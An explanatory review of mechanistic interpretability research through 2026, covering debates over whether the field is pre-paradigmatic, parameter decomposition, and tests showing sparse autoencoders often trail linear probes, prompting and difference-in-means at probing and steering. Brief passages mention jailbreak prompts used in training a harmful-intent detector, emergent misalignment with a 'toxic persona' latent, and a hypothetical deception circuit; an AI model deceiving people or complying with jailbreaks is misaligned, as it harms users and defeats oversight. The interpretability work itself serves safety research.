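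The claim that mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from neuroscience drew the most doubt. A commenter with a neuroscience background noted that many of the shared ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, and that almost every science tests a system by turning parts of it up or down. Another complained that Sharkey's history ignored the wider literature on explainable AI, where many of the same problems had already come up. Sharkey had conceded in the post that the choice of parent field is subjective, and that someone who sees mechanistic interpretability as a branch of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic. The second wave is easier to defend as a paradigm, because its researchers did the sort of shared puzzle-solving that Kuhn expected of a field with one. For example, they noticed that the sparsity penalty makes SAEs underestimate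 how active their latents are, and several teams then proposed fixes.

### From activations to parameters

Sharkey's candidate for a way out was parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It treats all the parameters as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of components:

$$\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \ldots + \theta_C$$

There are infinitely many ways to do this. The method looks for one in which each component is simple and as few as possible are needed for any given input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, then removing it should make no difference to text that doesn't use that fact. Components that meet these conditions are candidates for the network's "mechanisms", and Sharkey took mechanisms, not features, as the basic units. In theory this answers most of his list:

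| Problem | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| No definition of "feature" | A feature is a property of the input that activates a mechanism |
| Unclear boundaries of multidimensional features | They come from multidimensional mechanisms, which the shortest description of the network picks out |
| Unexplained arrangement of features | Features lie where later mechanisms need them |
| Missing, split and absorbed features | Components must add up to the real weights, so nothing is left out and there is a limit to how finely they can divide |
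| Representations spread over several layers or attention heads | One component can include weights from all of them |

Adam Shai, whose research on the geometry of representations Tan had cited in his essay, doubted that this was so new. He replaced "Parameter Decomposition" with "Activation Decomposition" in Sharkey's argument, defined mechanisms as circuits of decomposed activations, and found that the argument read just as well. He suspected that researchers had merely been careless with words such as "feature", and usually meant representations that play a causal role. Sharkey replied that he had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a third wave, and that it kept most of the second wave's ideas because he designed it to fix that wave's problems.

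Shai's substitution is an effective objection to the new definition of a feature, but less effective against the requirement that the components add up to the real weights, since an SAE's dictionary has no such fixed total. Other commenters questioned how much that requirement achieves, because a decomposition could explain many small components and leave one large component that nobody understands, and two unrelated mechanisms might both need the full strength of the same weight.

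The method has since changed considerably. The first version, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it, kept only the components with the most influence on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach cheaper, but its test models were only slightly larger. The first full language model came with Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix as

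$$W = \Delta + \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent that reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes to another, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the total exact, and training keeps $\Delta$ small. A separate network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent for every token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by some number between $g_c$ and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. Some of these numbers are random, and others come from an adversarial optimiser that searches for the combination that changes the output most.

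This test discourages splitting. If the method divided one real mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as important for each input, the output would be right with all the other copies switched off. But the random and adversarial tests switch many of those copies back on, and together they push the output too far and in the wrong direction. Sharkey had expected in 2025 that requiring the parts to add up to the original weights would be enough to prevent splitting. Braun and colleagues now attribute the prevention mostly to the ablation test, which is also a better answer to Shai.

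Their model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 were important for an average token. When they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed roughly the same. In transcoders, by contrast, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, latents kept splitting as the dictionaries grew. The subcomponents also worked for attention layers, where earlier methods had performed poorly, and usually spanned several heads.

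The reconstruction is much less impressive. Braun and colleagues compared its predictions with those of the original model at earlier stages of training. With every subcomponent switched on and the unexplained remainder left out, the copy matched the model at 82% of its training compute, so the remainder was small. With only the important subcomponents, the figure fell to 8–12%. The adversary could also destroy the output given a long enough search, although Braun and colleagues do not think complete resistance is desirable. The method beat transcoders at balancing sparsity and accuracy under the usual training objectives, but it had no clear lead when both had the same objective.

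The LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A reader worried that the method relies on each component mattering for only a few tokens, while a circuit behind deception might be active much of the time. One of the researchers replied that the method had found a mechanism used on nearly every token, but agreed that it would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all of them were always active. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey say that decomposing a large model is also costly and risky because it needs so much computing power. They propose recovering only the components that handle chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large catch-all component. This is more practical, but it no longer provides a complete account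 of the network, which is what made the method attractive.

### Arguing over the word

Under Sharkey's post, the commenter TsviBT asked what else to call a field that has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Tan suggested "mech interp lacks good paradigms", which he noted was also shorter, and linked to his essay. TsviBT replied that people need a word for the concept, and that an adjective would mark out a category of fields with shared features and help people discuss how to do research in them. Tan asked what defined the category beyond the lack of a good paradigm. TsviBT answered that a good paradigm also seems possible and desirable, and that its absence should shape current work.

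Much of this dispute is about wording. Sharkey, Tan and TsviBT all thought that the existing framework was inadequate, and Sharkey wrote that a field can have a paradigm even if its researchers are unhappy with it. By 2024 mechanistic interpretability had a shared framework, so it was not pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense. Tan repeated Kuhn's view that research in a pre-paradigmatic field is mostly random fact-gathering, but that hardly describes a period when so many researchers were improving the same tool. Tan's phrase "lacks good paradigms" is more accurate than "pre-paradigmatic" because it criticises the framework without denying that it exists.

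Shai asked whether the label should change what an ordinary researcher does. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey answered that he wasn't sure it had much practical importance. They disagreed mainly about how far the field must look for something better. Shai thought that computational neuroscience lacked the right framework, and cited as weak evidence that its approach had achieved little on artificial networks, where experiments are easy. Sharkey expected the answer to lie closer to current ideas, although he supported more distant searches too. He argued that slow progress in neuroscience is little evidence of how far away the right framework is, and that a nearby idea may be more likely to become the next paradigm because researchers have to agree to adopt it.

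## What later tests of sparse autoencoders showed (2024–2026)

Tan raised three doubts about SAEs. An SAE might only be clustering similar activations, its readable latents might reflect the text more than the model, and nobody had shown that it beat simpler tools at anything important. By late 2026, researchers had run experiments on all three.

### Clustering

Stefan Heimersheim ran almost the test that Tan had proposed, a comparison of SAEs with k-means. K-means replaces each activation $a$ with the nearest of a fixed set of centres $c_j$, and this makes it very similar to an SAE with one active latent. The squared distance to a centre is

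$$|a - c_j|^2 = |a|^2 - 2\left(c_j \cdot a - \tfrac{1}{2}|c_j|^2\right)$$

$|a|^2$ is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest value in the brackets. An SAE encoder with direction $c_j$ and offset $-\tfrac{1}{2}|c_j|^2$ computes this value. The SAE can also adjust the strength of its latent, so with one active latent it should do at least as well as k-means.

Heimersheim tested k-means on two layers of Pythia-70m, using roughly 4,000 or 16,000 clusters to match the sizes of the available SAEs. K-means explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs, but better SAEs often exceeded 90%. His first version had put k-means as high as 90%, level with SAEs with over 100 active latents. Two other researchers found errors, mainly that he was comparing figures based on different definitions of explained variance. After correcting them, he considered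 the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs. Someone who repeated the test on GPT-2 got about 87% for k-means and 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents.

Heimersheim called this a weekend experiment and warned that the SAEs might be weak ones. He also got 70–85% explained variance on random data, but told readers not to trust this figure because he hadn't checked the code. If it is right, high explained variance is poor evidence that k-means or the SAEs have found anything specific to language. Tan had wanted to compare the whole trade-off between L0 and error, but k-means provides only the point where L0 is 1. Heimersheim found no way to assign several clusters to one activation that improved much on this.

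Better reconstruction would not have settled Tan's deeper worry, because in his animal example, the latents for legs and tails and the latents for whole animals both reconstruct the activations perfectly.

### Readable latents from random networks

If latents are readable because an SAE has found the model's own concepts, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should have fewer readable latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents based on examples of text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activated the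 latent.

The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest, the random networks scored noticeably lower. As a control, Heap's team gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance.

One possible reason is that the text itself is sparse. Suppose that the vectors entering a layer are $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of mostly inactive features, $D$ holds their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

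$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The features have new directions but are as sparse as before, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make their inputs sparser, but could not tell which effect mattered more.

In the trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract things, while latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore rejected the conclusion that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Their result undermines average readability scores as evidence, and Tan had made a similar argument about hand-picked latents.

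Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another, they trained the directions but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more. The second version nearly matched ordinary SAEs in explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), readability (0.87 against 0.90) and detecting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72). It also matched them at editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak (0.73 against 0.72).

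These near-ties are less damaging than they look, because a similarity of 0.8 still lets a latent's direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, usually have a similarity of about 0.02. With the directions fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Only detection held up, perhaps because some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance.

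A second experiment is harder to explain away. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained around 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction and miss most of the features, even when the activations are built to have superposition. Korznikov's team described the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

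Harder tests do separate trained SAEs from random ones. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a test on the circuit for indirect object identification, where an SAE with frozen decoder directions did markedly worse at controlling the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested how well SAEs match corresponding items in areas such as formal mathematics and knowledge graphs. A trained SAE beat a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The random dictionary did worse than the model's raw activations. Training an SAE does capture something real, but the standard scores are poor at measuring how much.

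### What an SAE leaves out

Another way to judge an SAE is to put its reconstruction back into the model and see how well the model still predicts text. Many papers report the "loss recovered", which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error. Lucius Bushnaq thought this measure was misleading, because zeroing a layer destroys the model and almost any replacement looks good in comparison. In an example from the discussion of his argument, the error is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE and 13 with the layer zeroed. The SAE recovers 10/11, or 91%, even though an increase from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability.

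Bushnaq preferred to measure the damage from inserting an SAE by how much compute it would take to train a model that performs equally badly. From published scaling curves, he estimated that inserting a state-of-the-art SAE usually reduced a model's effective training compute by more than 90%, and sometimes by more than 99%. The best result he knew of was an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, which kept about 10%. These figures are for one SAE in one layer, and studying a circuit requires several.

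The estimate is rough. Bushnaq could not convert most papers' results, and another researcher noted that the right scaling curve is hard to find. For comparison, the parameter decomposition by Braun and colleagues lost about as much when they kept only the important parts, though that loss was for the whole network. Accurate reconstruction is also not enough by itself, since the model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly without explaining them. Still, someone who studies only an SAE's latents is studying a much weaker model than the original.

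### Simpler tools did better

The lost detail could be unimportant. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on a practical task, detecting when a user intends harm. They compared SAE latents with a linear probe trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The training data mixed harmful and harmless requests and included several jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into complying. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

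The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data well. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Smith's team had expected the SAE to have the advantage, because a probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

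The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. It scored 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on new data, so the SAE had discarded some of the information that mattered. This loss does not explain the whole failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have latents for the accidental patterns too.

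Early on, the SAE revealed a flaw in the dataset. A latent for question marks separated the two classes well because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed the dataset, which probably also helped the linear probe that the SAE was being compared with. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) also found SAEs useful for spotting such flaws, but got similar results with simpler methods. They tested SAE probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, mislabelled examples and unfamiliar data, and found no consistent advantage. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recalled that promising results had misled them several times, until the improvement disappeared when they compared it with a strong baseline.

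Smith and colleagues decided to put less work into basic SAE research. They said the probing results alone would not have justified this, but other groups had reported that SAEs also failed at steering models and making them forget knowledge. They argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it would be easier to find cases where SAEs clearly win. They suspected the field had put too much effort into SAEs, but they kept them as one tool among several and did not think everyone should stop working on them.

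### Steering and AxBench

The best-known failure at steering came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The steering task is to make a model work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

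$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

This is close to zero if any rating is, so a method gains nothing by forcing in the concept and ruining the answer. A separate task is to detect whether a concept is present in a text. These are the averages for some of the methods:

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
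| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means, which works much like Tan's steering vectors, beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering with them, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own published labels. Part of the problem was the automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues said were often shallow. Choosing latents with labelled examples instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. But word counting did about as well at detection as the improved SAE, and choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

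Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the usual method picks the wrong latents for steering. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both strongly. The team amplified each latent while the model read a neutral phrase, and checked whether the words associated with that latent became more likely. Keeping only latents that passed a threshold on this test raised the steering scores for the two layers of the larger Gemma model to 0.546 and 0.470, still below LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580.

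Arad and colleagues described this as a two- to threefold improvement, but filtering accounts for only part of it. Their scores without filtering were 0.293 and 0.387, already above AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140, so filtering multiplied them by about 1.9 and 1.2. It also removed concepts with unsuitable latents from the SAE's average, while the LoRA scores covered every concept.

A year later Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled latents with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for latents that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere, kept the 50 best matches for each site, and tuned the steering strength for each match. With these changes, SAEs matched LoRA on several sites but still did worse than prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the concepts were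 probably easier.

Together the replies show that AxBench underestimated what SAE latents can do. The main attraction of SAEs was that they need no labelled data, and the replies do not restore this advantage because Jørgensen and Hansen's method requires labels. The two researchers called steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" and thought it more useful for checking what a latent means than for running a product.

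### The case for partial understanding

In the comments on the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing test was not really a test of SAEs, since even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers. A rule based on a few clear concepts is not guaranteed to work best on new data, he argued. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance. He took the size of the gap as a sign that SAEs had missed the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not a real concept for the model.

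Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the dataset. A linear probe learns the dataset's concept, whereas an SAE might learn the model's. Predicting what the model does next, such as whether it refuses, would be a fairer test. This is a good objection to using the result as evidence about the model's concepts, but it does little to help someone who wants a harm detector.

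Marks conceded more than he disputed. He thought that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate list of what a model represents, and that they should now lower their expectations. He had never needed such a list himself. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate understanding should already be useful. He was content to treat SAEs as fancy clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms.

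His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. Researchers can find the latents related to gender and switch them off, without a dataset that separates gender from profession. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but thought the method could still help where no such shortcut exists.

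The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers do not know which concept to look for, because an SAE can suggest one, whereas a linear probe needs the concept chosen in advance. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, which Tan had helped discover, and found a "toxic persona" latent that partly controlled the effect.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, also from 2025, extends this kind of exploration from single latents to the steps between them. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and help reproduce the output of that layer and later ones. Researchers draw a graph of how the latents influence each other on a particular prompt. They prune the graph and adjust it by hand. When a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the graph shows latents for Texas leading to Austin. A participant in the DeepMind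 thread who saw SAEs as a clustering method liked this work partly because researchers no longer assumed that the latents were the model's true units. A researcher who had worked on the DeepMind experiments also called it exciting, but saw many obstacles before SAEs would make AI safer.

### SAEs in late 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made its change of direction a general policy at the end of 2025. The team calls the policy "pragmatic interpretability". It judges methods by whether they help with concrete safety problems, and tries simple ones first. This is close to Tan's call for "killer applications", but it doesn't aim for the general theory he hoped for. The policy also counts against SAEs because they take so much computing power to train. Training Gemma Scope, the team's own public collection of SAEs, took more than a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-3, while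 a linear probe takes almost none.

The approach depends on choosing the right problems. Marks had welcomed the interest in applications but thought researchers often picked ones where interpretability had little chance of helping. Simple methods that work on today's models may also fail on later models, so there is reason to keep developing deeper methods before they are needed. Sharkey and his colleagues are still pursuing a fuller account through parameter decomposition. In its 2026 research on curved representations, Goodfire looks for whole shapes in activation space, which an SAE may spread across many latents.

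SAEs are now also used on models other than language models, where some of the same problems have appeared. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes 15 SAEs trained on a model of astronomical images. Each contained a direction that changed the model's output more than a random one did, but only two of these directions beat a simple difference in means. Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18 percentage points, so a researcher who had trained a single SAE could have concluded either that SAEs beat the difference in means or that they don't.
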